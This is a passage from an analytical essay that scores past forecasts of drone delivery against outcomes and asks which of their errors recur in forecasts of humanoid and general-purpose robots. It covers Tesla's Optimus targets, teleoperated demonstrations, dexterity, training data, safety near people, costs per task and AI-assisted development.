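Crowds did well on near-term questions about the FAA. On Metaculus, 85 people gave a 19 percent chance to *The FAA to soon open the door to commercial use* (2015), which resolved as "no" in June 2016. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2018, will the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration grant a* (2017) was about a waiver for Amazon to test its drones. The 414 forecasters finished at 95 percent for "no" and were right. That final figure is less impressive because a waiver that hadn't arrived by late December was unlikely to arrive by New Year.

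Forecasting questions about delivery volume haven't resolved yet. In October 2024, 25 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will aerial drones deliver 100 million or more parcels in the US* put the chance of reaching that number by 2050 at 56 percent. If drones made about 2.5 million deliveries in the US in 2026 and the annual number doubled every year, it would pass 100 million in 2032.

The 12 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the maximum number of drone deliveries* were far more optimistic. By August 2026 they expected 500 million deliveries worldwide in the best year before 2031. That is exactly Amazon's target, which the question page lists first among the reasons to expect more deliveries. Deliveries would have to more than triple every year for four years to reach it. The forecasters may have good reasons, but if they started from Amazon's target, their forecast isn't an independent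 check on it.

### How accurate are technology forecasts in general?

Four studies scored large sets of forecasts.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared predicted dates with actual ones. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), ten senior US Army scientists scored 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources, one of them a novel, published between 1991 and 2000. *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), written for the firm Arb Research, scored nonfiction predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

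| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | A panel judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50%; about 80% in computing and communication |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast's time span, early or late | 38 to 39% up to ten years ahead; 14% beyond that |
| Kott and Perconti | A working system existed somewhere, even as an experiment | 76%; 87% for information technology, 65% for physical technology |
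| Leech | Scorers judged the prediction correct | About half for Asimov and Clarke, about 35% for Heinlein |

Much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent comes from how the studies define success. Kott and Perconti would score a forecast that drones would deliver parcels by 2018 as entirely true, because Amazon did it once near Cambridge. Fye and colleagues allow a five-year forecast 18 months of leeway, and Bezos missed that by years. Kott and Perconti prefer to score readiness because adoption also depends on markets and competitors. That makes sense for an army laboratory choosing what to research, but a carrier deciding how many vans to buy needs to know about adoption.

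Kott and Perconti also deleted the forecasters' caveats. If a source wrote that a technology was possible given enough progress, they scored it as a plain prediction. This makes the 76 percent score more impressive, since the forecasters had not fully committed to those predictions. But the scorers gave partial credit and judged the forecasts about two years before they came due.

Albright found that forecasts about information were more accurate than forecasts about physical things, as did Kott and Perconti. Albright suggests that steady trends of rising capability and falling cost in computing were already visible in 1967. Drone delivery had no such record in 2016, and McKinsey had to estimate future costs from assumptions about wages and supervision. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and autonomous or robotic technologies were more accurate than others, and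 could not explain why. Because that category combines computers and robots, the finding may be weak evidence about robots alone.

They also found that quantitative methods best predicted when an event would occur, while experts best predicted whether it would occur at all. Bezos's forecast fits the second finding, since he was right that Amazon would deliver by drone but wrong about the date. The first finding doesn't justify McKinsey's 80 percent, because a detailed calculation can contain many numbers without including any measured trend.

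### Who gains from an early date?

Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, but in delivery, 15 of the 16 forecasts in the score table were too optimistic. Alibaba's was the exception, and only if one counts other companies' vans. Something about delivery, or about who was forecasting it, made the forecasts lean optimistic.

Money may help explain why most forecasts were too early. A company that announces an early date may attract investors, engineers and partners right away, and it loses little if the date slips. Consultancies sell advice about the changes they predict, and clients have less reason to buy it if the change is 20 years away. McKinsey told companies in 2016 to act at once, and Gartner gave similar advice with its 2020 forecast.

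Investment banks have a further advantage because many of their forecasts can't be checked until long after clients have acted. *Drone technology*, a 2021 review of the field, reports that Morgan Stanley's 2021 estimate put the market for urban air mobility, which includes air taxis as well as delivery, at $9 trillion by 2050, or $19 trillion if things went very well. The bank had just cut its estimate by 30 percent from 2018, and nobody can check the new figure for another 24 years.

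Few people check forecasts when they come due. Muehlhauser (2019) looked at long-range forecasting exercises in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* and found that incentives for accuracy were usually weak or unclear. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises had gone back to score the forecasts.

But interests alone don't determine what a forecaster will publish. Gartner also sells research to clients, and its cautious 2017 press release advertised a report to them. The best evidence that interests distorted forecasts is a gap between what people said in public and what they believed in private. Amazon's drone team knew the late-2019 deadline was unrealistic, and the company's internal cost projections were much more pessimistic than its public statements. No comparable documents have come out of McKinsey, whose consultants may have believed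 their forecast.

### The planning fallacy

People can also be too optimistic without intending to mislead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Planners imagine the steps going as intended and pay too little attention to how long similar projects took.

Company forecasts of when a service would start fit this well.

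| Forecast | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos, 2013: Amazon's drone service | 4 to 5 years | 9 years | 1.8 to 2.3 |
| Amazon, 2019: deliveries "within months" | 12 months at most | 42 months | At least 3.5 |
| Zipline, 2023: first P2 deliveries | About 10 months | About 22 months | 2.2 |
| Carbon, 2023: Amazon drones in Britain | 14 months | 28 months | 2 |

Most of these services took about twice as long as the company had said. The table leaves out services that never opened, so the typical ratio of actual to promised time must be higher across all announcements. Yet Serve Robotics deployed its 2,000 robots on time, and Walmart opened its promised drone hubs. Those companies were mostly repeating work they already knew how to do, while Amazon still had to design a reliable drone and get approval to fly it.

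The planning fallacy doesn't explain the largest errors well. McKinsey and Gartner were forecasting other people's projects, and they missed by factors in the hundreds or thousands. They may have adopted the companies' optimism, as McKinsey did when it repeated developers' claims about how many sidewalk robots one person could supervise. But they also made a mistake that forecasters can make without a personal stake in the project.

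### Five likely conditions

Cheap, widespread drone delivery required several things at once. Regulators had to allow flights beyond the operator's sight, the drones had to be reliable, and one person had to be able to supervise many of them. Enough customers also had to place orders, and couriers had to remain more expensive. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 thought that each of these five conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met by 2026. Each one looks safe enough to assume. But if they are independent, the chance that all five are met is

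0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

A forecaster who treats each condition as settled will therefore be confident in something that is twice as likely to fail as to happen.

Real conditions are seldom independent. The general rule is to multiply the chance of the first condition by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given both, and so on.

| Relationship between the five conditions | Chance that all are met |
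|---|---|
| Independent | 33% |
| Each later condition has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are met | 52% |
| All are met together or fail together | 80% |
| Each fails in a different fifth of possible futures | 0% |

In drone delivery, most of the links between steps probably raise the odds of overall success. Regulators are more likely to approve a reliable drone, and busy depots lower the cost of each flight. The combined probability is therefore somewhere between 33 and 80 percent. A few links lower the odds, since a successful but noisy service can turn neighbours against the drones. SciCast sensibly let users link the Amazon question to one about FAA rulings, so that a change in one forecast automatically changed the other.

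Dates are even more sensitive than probabilities to the number of conditions that must be met. Suppose a forecaster estimates a date for each of five conditions without bias, so that each has a 50 percent chance of being met by then. If all five estimates are 2020 and the conditions are independent, the service has about a 3 percent chance (0.5^5) of being ready by 2020, because it must wait for the slowest condition. A 2020 forecast for the service would therefore almost always be too early, even though each estimate was unbiased.

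A condition can also be met in name only. In June 2015 a senior FAA official, Michael Whitaker, told Congress that the rule for commercial drones "will be in place within a year". At the same hearing, an Amazon executive said the company would be ready to deliver once the rules were in place (Fortune, 2015). Whitaker was nearly right about the date, but the rule, Part 107, required drones to stay within the operator's sight, so it did not allow the delivery service Amazon planned.

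Multiplying probabilities can mislead sceptics too. Anyone can make a forecast look hopeless by splitting it into 20 conditions, some of which may turn out to be unnecessary. The final American rule for flights beyond the operator's sight was one such unnecessary condition.

### Do people remember only the failures?

Bezos's forecast is famous partly because it failed. Reporters returned to it on its fifth anniversary and again in 2026, while hardly anyone has had a reason to revisit Gartner's cautious 2017 press release. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on similarly selective examples, with believers listing forecasts that came true and skeptics listing famous failures.

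This selection can make forecasters as a group look much worse than they are. In an invented example, 100 analysts guess when a service will open, with guesses spread evenly from 2015 to 2034. The service opens in 2025, so the middle of the group is almost exactly right. But newspapers quote only the ten analysts with the earliest guesses, 2015 and 2016, and readers conclude that analysts are always about ten years too early.

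The score table probably has some of this bias, because bold forecasts are easier to find. The bias affects conclusions about forecasters in general, but not the size of McKinsey's error, which would be the same if no newspaper had covered its 2016 study.

Selection can also hide failures. When start-ups close, their forecasts disappear, and forecasters like to advertise their successes. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that 86 percent of his predictions were correct. Luu checked a list that a supporter had cited for that figure and scored 7 percent as correct. Most of the difference must come from how generously each side scored the same predictions, so even a complete list needs clear scoring rules. Lists of forecasts also omit developments that nobody predicted, which Kott and Perconti consider one of the most serious limits of their study.

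One remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. Leech's three writers, for example, were famous for their fiction rather than for correct forecasts. Another remedy is to follow one forecaster over time. Gartner's delivery forecasts of 2017, 2019 and 2020 include one success and two errors, each probably by a factor of more than 100. Three forecasts are a very small sample, but a list of famous failures would have left out the success.

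## Which of these errors recur in forecasts of general-purpose robots?

In April 2026, Gartner predicted that half of new warehouses in developed markets will be "robot-centric" by 2030, with people needed only for exceptions (Gartner, 2026). The forecast specifies a quantity, a place and a date, but the quantity is the number of warehouses designed this way, so a warehouse would still count if its robots failed and its owner then hired 300 people. Gartner also expects most companies to need several types of robot, so the forecast could come true without any general-purpose robots, meaning robots that can do many kinds of physical work in places built for people.

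Most forecasts of general-purpose robots are about humanoids. Their makers argue that buildings, tools and jobs already suit the human body, so one machine could eventually do nearly all manual work.

### Targets and results

The best-known targets are for Optimus, the humanoid Tesla is developing. In June 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected one or two thousand to be working in its factories in 2025. On a call with investors in January 2025, transcribed in *Elon Musk reveals massive plans for Tesla and Optimus* (Steiner, 2025), he said the internal plan was to build roughly 10,000 that year. He thought Tesla would probably miss that number but would make "several thousand", and was confident they would do useful things by December. He hoped output would then grow tenfold a year, or at least fivefold. In March 2025 he set targets of 5,000 robots for that year and 50,000 for 2026,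 according to Investing.com's *Musk: Tesla to build 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025*.

In January 2026 Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories were not using it "in a material way". Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026) found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds of the robots in 2025.

*Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report that Tesla made a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter and several hundred a week in August. If "several hundred" means 300 to 800 and the pace holds until December, Tesla will have built about 7,000 to 18,000 in 2026. On those assumptions, the March 2025 target was too high by a factor of three to seven, a small error compared with those in drone forecasts.

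The forecasts were much further off about how much work the robots would do. Tesla uses most of these robots for testing, training and data collection, and the few in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) points out that Tesla's third-quarter report gave no figures for Optimus output, orders or revenue.

Musk had also hoped that other companies could use Optimus in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 he predicted useful robots at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027. A shortage of parts may delay that too. Tesla is building a production line for a million robots a year, and the Chinese technology site QbitAI writes that a million robots would need 14 million harmonic reducers (a type of gear used in robot joints), which is six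 times current world output.

Chinese companies ship far more humanoids than Tesla sells. IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026) cites the research firm IDC's count of nearly 25,000 shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives other counts for the same six months, ranging from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. These differences are too small to change any of the scores below.

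IDC expects makers to ship more than 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030, a forecast it recently raised by about half. If they ship 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026, shipments will have to roughly double every year to reach that total. Shipments are currently growing much faster than that, so the forecast looks achievable as a count of machines. Morgan Stanley forecast in 2025 that about a billion humanoids would be in use by 2050.

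| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024: 1,000 to 2,000 Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories | End of 2025 | No material use in January 2026 | At least 11 months late |
| Musk, January 2025: several thousand built in the year | End of 2025 | No evidence of hundreds | Ratio probably over 10 |
| Musk, March 2025: 50,000 built in the year | End of 2026 | Perhaps 7,000 to 18,000 by the end of the year | Ratio of 3 to 7 |
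| Musk: other companies use Optimus ("hopefully") | End of 2026 | Tesla now expects late 2027 | About 1 year late, if the new date holds |
| UBTech: 5,000 of its Walker S robots shipped in the year | End of 2026 | About 1,000 humanoids of all models in the first half | Open |
| IDC: over 750,000 humanoids shipped in the year | 2030 | Nearly 25,000 in half a year | Open |
| Gartner: half of new warehouses robot-centric | 2030 | Too early to tell | Open |
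| Morgan Stanley: about a billion humanoids in use | 2050 | Too early to tell | Open |

In contrast to Tesla, the Chinese maker UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target during the year from an initial 2,000 to 3,000 Walker S robots, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). To reach the new target, it must ship at least four times as many robots in the second half of the year as in the first.

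### Demonstrations with a hidden operator

Amazon's drone flew itself to its Cambridge customer in 2016. Some well-known humanoid demonstrations have shown less autonomy than that, because a person was controlling the robot remotely (teleoperation). Electrek reports that Tesla relied heavily on teleoperation when its robots handed out water bottles in public.

A teleoperated demonstration shows that the robot's motors and hands can do the task when a person makes the decisions, but not that the robot can do the task alone. The labour saving depends on the robot working alone.

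Robots can look less capable in independent trials. In October 2025, Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried Neo, a home robot made by 1X. A person operated it throughout, and it still took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Better software alone would not have made the robot as fast as a person, since a person was already supplying its judgement.

Other robots work without an operator but follow a rehearsed routine. Musk himself argued in October 2026 that many humanoid demonstrations are scripted and would not hold up in the real world (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). He promised to show, within a month or two, a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance. Such a video would be more informative, but viewers would also need to know how many attempts the robot needed.

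Much of the humanoid market consists of demonstrations and research. By IDC's count, 69 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to research and education, performances, and government centres that collect training data, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. 杨 reports that Counterpoint, another research firm, puts manufacturing at 13 percent of shipments and warehousing at 5 percent. Those two uses together account for about 4,000 robots in six months. Sales of robots that dance at shopping centres are real, but they are little evidence of whether a robot can replace a shop worker.

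Some signs from factories are better. AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of robots working on production lines for electronics and car parts. In March 2026 another Chinese maker, Galbot, announced that its robot had passed acceptance on a production line at the battery maker CATL. A customer's acceptance test is stronger evidence than a film because the customer has a reason to look for faults. But shipment figures don't include the number of parts a robot handles per shift without help, which would be the equivalent of a drone operator's daily deliveries.

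The demonstration error therefore carries over strongly. With hidden operators, it can even be worse than it was for drones.

### Many jobs, each with its own edge cases

A delivery drone does one job with many exceptions, while a general-purpose robot has to do many jobs, each with its own exceptions. Household jobs also take many steps. If tidying a kitchen takes 50 actions and each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the robot finishes without a mistake in about 61 percent of attempts (0.99^50).

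Measured success rates have been lower. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, teams competed to automate 50 long household tasks in simulated homes. The winners, Larchenko and colleagues, scored 26 percent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. That result is a year old, and a simulated task can be harder or easier than the same task in a real home.

Unfamiliar rooms may be less of a problem than the tasks themselves. In *π0.5* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots in homes not included in their training data. After training in about 100 places, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained in the test homes. Most of the remaining failures must therefore have had causes other than the new surroundings.

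Lambert reports that Tesla's robots still can't handle general tasks, that their hands are fragile, and that suppliers struggle to maintain quality at high volume.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, a former MIT professor who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks the usual training methods will not give humanoid robots dexterity. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, starts from machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models. He argues that in each case engineers first converted the raw signal into a form that preserved what mattered. Speech systems, for example, used methods that telephone engineers had developed to compress voices. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store and replay touch.

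Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure have said they train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman needed seven seconds to take a match from a box and light it, and four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and Brooks thinks robots will need a level of touch sensing that nobody has yet built.

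The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman had learned the task with touch and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot could learn from the start to rely on other signals. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the essay and suggested infrared, ultrasonic and other sensors. Brooks replied that he was arguing only against using ordinary cameras alone. Another reader mentioned a woman who was born without a sense of touch and has a job. Brooks answered that her work as a law clerk doesn't need the dexterity of factory work or nursing, and that nobody without touch can find an object in a bag they can't see into.

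The success of language models is a harder objection. Many researchers, including Brooks, had expected a machine to need experience of the world to use language well, but text turned out to be enough. Video might likewise contain more about touch than it appears to. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which had cameras and simple two-finger grippers, made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. This suggests robots can do much useful work without a fine sense of touch, but it doesn't refute Brooks's claim, which is about matching human hands. Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a buttoned shirt with one sleeve inside out.

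In the essay, Brooks also puts the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity more than ten years away, so after September 2035. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects that up to 1 January 2036, robots in commercial use will still be far less dexterous than people, and walking humanoids will remain unsafe at close range unless someone invents a new kind of mechanism.

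Rodney Brooks has scored his own predictions every January since 2018, which few forecasters do. *Rodney Brooks Prediction Scorecard for 2023* explains that many of the older ones say something will happen "no earlier than" a given year, so an early success would prove them wrong. In mid-2026, Brooks dropped the long tables from 2018 but kept the yearly updates and the five newer forecasts (*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

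Brooks also has an interest in the outcome, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. Whether his 2035 forecast proves right depends partly on what people call a humanoid. He predicts that the word will come to include machines with wheels and simple grippers. Galbot, which Counterpoint ranks among the humanoid makers, already sells a two-armed robot on wheels for factories. If that robot makes money, some readers will say that Brooks was wrong, although he expected such machines to succeed.

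### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that robots lack data of every kind. In *Good old-fashioned engineering can close the 100,000-year "data gap" in robotics* (2025), he compares the data available to robots with the text used to train language models, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read. Reading 12 trillion words at 230 words a minute, day and night, would take about 99,000 years, which roughly matches his figure.

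One proposed way to get the data is to generate it in simulation. That has worked well for walking and acrobatics, but Goldberg thinks it works much less well for handling objects, where small errors in friction or shape matter. Another is to collect it with a fleet of robots. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in its "Optimus Academy". They would need five to ten years of nonstop work to collect 100,000 years of experience. The 750,000 robots that IDC expects makers to ship in 2030 could do it in seven weeks.

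This comparison is crude, since a year of robot experience isn't equivalent to a year of reading. Robots may need less data than language models did, and thousands of robots repeating one task learn less per hour than robots doing varied tasks. But the comparison shows that the data gap could close quickly once many robots are at work. Reaching that number is difficult because customers won't buy that many robots until the robots are useful.

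Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful at narrow jobs now, so that they collect data while they earn money. He co-founded a company that sells parcel-sorting robots on this principle. In China, governments get around the problem differently, by buying robots for data-collection centres before the robots can do profitable work.

Both arguments explain why a robot that succeeds at one task may fail at the next, though neither proves that progress will be slow. Drone forecasters made the mistake of generalising from easy addresses. Forecasts of general-purpose robots are highly prone to the same error, more so for homes than for a single production line.

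### Safety near people

Regulation has held back humanoids much less than drones. Factories can already use humanoids inside a workcell, an area with barriers that keep people out. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, maker of the humanoid Digit, wrote that safety rules allow this for robots in general. Shipments could therefore grow fivefold in a year without a new law. Chinese companies have also begun selling small humanoids to consumers.

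Brooks advises staying at least three metres away from full-size walking robots. They balance by using powerful motors to correct every wobble, and if one falls, its legs can swing hard enough to injure someone. Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it can make a walking robot fall.

Videos of small humanoids can be misleading here because weight grows with the cube of height. If a robot is *s* times as tall and has the same proportions, then

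mass = *s*³ × the original mass

A robot twice as tall weighs eight times as much, and Brooks estimates that its movements involve at least eight times the energy. In a fall, its centre of mass also drops twice as far, so it hits the ground with 16 times the energy.

The International Organization for Standardization has been drafting ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The Agility commenter called 24 months a "conservative" timeline for an industrial robot that could safely leave its workcell. Brooks replied that all timelines are conservative until they are not. The 24 months end around autumn 2027.

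A standard can define what robot makers have to prove, and cautious buyers have a reason to wait until one exists. But a standard alone can't make a robot safe, just as faster action by the FAA could not have made Amazon's early drones fit for customers.

Liability could matter more as fleets grow. New European Union rules make manufacturers liable for harm from defective software as well as hardware in products they put on the market after 9 December 2026. As with drone crashes, even a low injury rate adds up in a large fleet. If full-size robots injured someone once every million hours of work, 100,000 of them each working 2,000 hours a year would injure about 200 people annually.

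So far, the regulatory error applies only weakly to general-purpose robots. A forecaster who expects robots to work behind barriers can mostly ignore it, and Gartner's human-optional warehouses would avoid it altogether because few people would be inside. But the largest forecasts assume that robots will take over people's jobs in places like shared kitchens and hospital wards, and a robot that has to stay behind a barrier can't simply do that.

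### Purchase price and cost per task

IDC values the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 at over $740 million, or about $30,000 each. Its growth figures imply that the average price fell by about a fifth in a year, although some of that may come from sales of smaller models. Someone who compares $30,000 with a worker's yearly pay might conclude that the robot pays for itself within a year. That comparison leaves out most of what matters:

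cost per task = (*P* ÷ *H* + *u* + *w* ÷ *n*) ÷ (*v* × *r*)

Here *P* is the purchase price and *H* the hours the robot works before it wears out. Upkeep and electricity cost *u* per hour, *w* is the hourly wage of a human helper, and *n* is the number of robots each helper looks after. The robot works at *v* times a person's speed, and a person does *r* tasks an hour.

Suppose a $30,000 robot works 4,000 hours a year for three years at half a person's speed. Upkeep costs $2 an hour, one helper, paid $25 an hour, looks after five robots, and a person does 20 tasks an hour. The robot then costs $19 for every hour of human work it replaces, or 95 cents per task, compared with $1.25 for a person. Apart from the robot's price, these numbers are invented, and changing some of them would change the result greatly.

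| Change to the example | Robot's cost per task |
|---|---|
| None | $0.95 |
| Price falls to $15,000 | $0.83 |
| Price rises to $100,000 | $1.53 |
| Robot works at a person's full speed | $0.48 |
| One helper for every 20 robots | $0.58 |
| One helper for every 2 robots | $1.70 |
| One operator for every robot | $2.95 |
| Robot lasts one year | $1.45 |
| Robot lasts one month | $9.70 |

Halving the price saves only 12 cents per task. Needing a helper for every two robots instead of every five adds 75 cents and makes the robot more expensive than the person. The last row is extreme, but Musk told investors in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. Replacing only the hands would cost less than replacing the whole robot.

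A reader of Brooks's essay suggested that robots could make up for being slow by working around the clock. In the example, doubling the hours to 8,000 a year saves 12 cents, the same as halving the robot's price. But the extra hours save nothing on the purchase if the robot wears out after a fixed number of hours of use rather than a fixed number of years.

The robot in the example does ten tasks an hour. If it fails at one in ten and each failure takes a helper three minutes to fix, then by the same formula one person could in principle look after 20 robots. A 90 percent success rate can therefore be good enough in a factory where failures are harmless, but not in a home where a failure can break a glass or injure a child.

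Wages also matter. China accounted for 77.9 percent of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). If workers and helpers there earn $6 an hour, a person costs 30 cents per task and the robot in the example costs 57 cents. Robots are selling fastest where they would save the least on wages, which fits IDC's finding that most buyers want them for research, shows and data rather than labour.

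The cost error recurs in any forecast that starts from the price of the robot. Humanoids also face cheaper competition from purpose-built machines, as drones did from full parcel vans. Brooks asks why anyone would choose a humanoid over such a machine in a space without people. For moving boxes across a flat warehouse floor, a wheeled robot is cheaper than a legged one and doesn't fall over.

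## Why might delivery be a poor guide to general-purpose robots?

Delivery drones are built for one job, and when Amazon's engineers taught theirs to tell a swimming pool from a driveway, that didn't help sidewalk robots get past kerbs, let alone help other machines fold shirts. Developers of general-purpose robots hope to avoid this problem by training one model on data from many robots and tasks, so that skills learned in one job carry over to the next. If that works, the delivery record is too pessimistic a guide, because robots won't have to learn each job from scratch.

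### Do shared models work on new tasks?

Most of these models, called vision-language-action models, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some of the best evidence that their skills transfer comes from Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which describes a model the company released in April. The company had collected laundry data with small, light robot arms, then asked the model to fold shirts with two heavy industrial arms. The model changed its grip to suit them and succeeded in 80 percent of attempts. Ten experienced remote operators, who had never folded shirts with those arms either, succeeded in 80.6 percent. Because the operators were using unfamiliar machinery, this doesn't mean that the robot folds as well as a person does by hand.

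Longer tasks are harder for robots. When Physical Intelligence asked a robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made some false starts and didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and the company then used those instructions to train it to do the job alone. The task was not entirely new, because the company found two episodes in its training data in which a robot closed an air fryer. With so much data, it is hard to establish what a model has never seen.

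The model often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks it was trained on, and 60 to 80 percent of the time on new ones. Even the lower rates could be useful where failures are harmless. With the speed and repair time in the earlier cost example, one helper could look after five to ten robots, as long as someone notices the failures. Generalist AI, another developer, told The Robot Report that some jobs need success rates above 99 percent. Getting from 80 to 99 percent would require eliminating 19 of every 20 failures.

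Benchmarks covering several models are less encouraging. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) tested 12 models in October without extra training and found that they had limited ability to generalise. Larger models did not consistently do better. *RoboCasa365* (2026) trained models on 300 sets of human demonstrations in simulation. The models did worse on multi-step tasks they had not seen, although some occasionally succeeded. According to *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), such models are usually more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of objects than to lighting or background. This sensitivity is a bigger problem in homes, where people move things like cups from day to day, than in factories, which can fix cameras and trays in place.

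The finding about size matters because much of the optimism about robots rests on language models, which improved predictably as they grew. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* argues that robot models can improve in the same way with more data and computing power. Both could be right, since *VLA-GAUGE* compares different developers' models, which differ in much more than size. The variety of the data may matter more. When Physical Intelligence removed the most varied fifth of its robot data, performance on new tasks fell much further than when it removed a random fifth.

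Robots may also need less data than Goldberg's 100,000-year comparison suggests. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours (about 57 years) of real-world data and says the model is starting to master simple tasks.

One family of Google DeepMind models can now also adapt to a different robot within a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, though the robots are still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a humanoid, controlled by these models, that follows a spoken or written request to fetch a watering can, walks a few steps with it and puts it in a bin on a shelf.

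Drone developers had no comparable way to transfer skills between jobs, so transfer is a real reason to expect faster progress with general-purpose robots. But it mainly shortens the time to a first success at a new job. Delivery forecasts mostly went wrong later, between the first success and a service that worked cheaply at most addresses.

### Does it help to work on private premises?

A warehouse robot needs no permission to use airspace or streets. Its owner can also remove steps from the building and keep visitors out, whereas a drone company has no such control over a suburb.

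This is a good reason not to expect the same regulatory delays, but it is little help in predicting volume, as Wing's years in Australia showed. Industrial robots have worked on private premises since General Motors installed the first one in 1961. Even without airspace rules to hold them back, their growth over those six decades has been steady. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new installations in 2024, a little more than twice as many as ten years earlier.

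Factories have had to program most of those robots separately for each job, and shared models might make that unnecessary. Even then, general-purpose robots would have to compete with cheaper purpose-built machines.

### Which parts of robotics can AI speed up?

In 2016 McKinsey's consultants had no reason to assume that AI would soon do much of the engineering itself. If AI makes part of a project faster, the new duration is

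new duration = *T* × (1 − *s* + *s* ÷ *k*)

where *T* is the original duration, *s* is the share of the time that AI can shorten, and *k* is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a robot takes ten years to develop, and half of that time goes on work AI can do ten times faster. The project then takes 5.5 years. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take five.

Control software is the clearest candidate for a speed-up. To train a simulated robot, engineers write a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma and colleagues had a language model write these formulas, and the model's formulas beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. AI has become much better at programming in the three years since. It can also write simulators and compare thousands of designs for a robot hand before anyone builds one. However,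 a simulated hand is only as accurate as its model of friction and wear, and engineers have to measure friction and wear on real hands.

Safety evidence takes longer to collect. By a statistical rule of thumb, a company needs about three million hours without an injury to be 95 percent confident that its robots injure people less than once every million hours. A pilot with 50 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to reach that total, while a fleet of 1,000 would take nine months. AI can't make those hours pass faster, but it could make the robots useful enough for customers to buy 1,000 of them. Regulators might also accept simulated hours if the simulation had been shown to predict real injuries.

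Factories are another bottleneck, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought think AI could eventually remove. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could first direct human workers, perhaps increasing physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers and build more robots. They estimate that the whole system could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology.

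That would be extraordinary for an entire economy, although it is no faster than the growth IDC forecasts for humanoid shipments. The estimate assumes that AI already does all the thinking work and robots can do all the physical work. It is therefore a forecast of how fast robots could multiply once they become capable, not of when they will become capable.

### Robotaxis were late, then grew fast

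Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are in some ways more like general-purpose robots than drones are. They use machine learning and operate around people, and their developers also missed deadlines for years.

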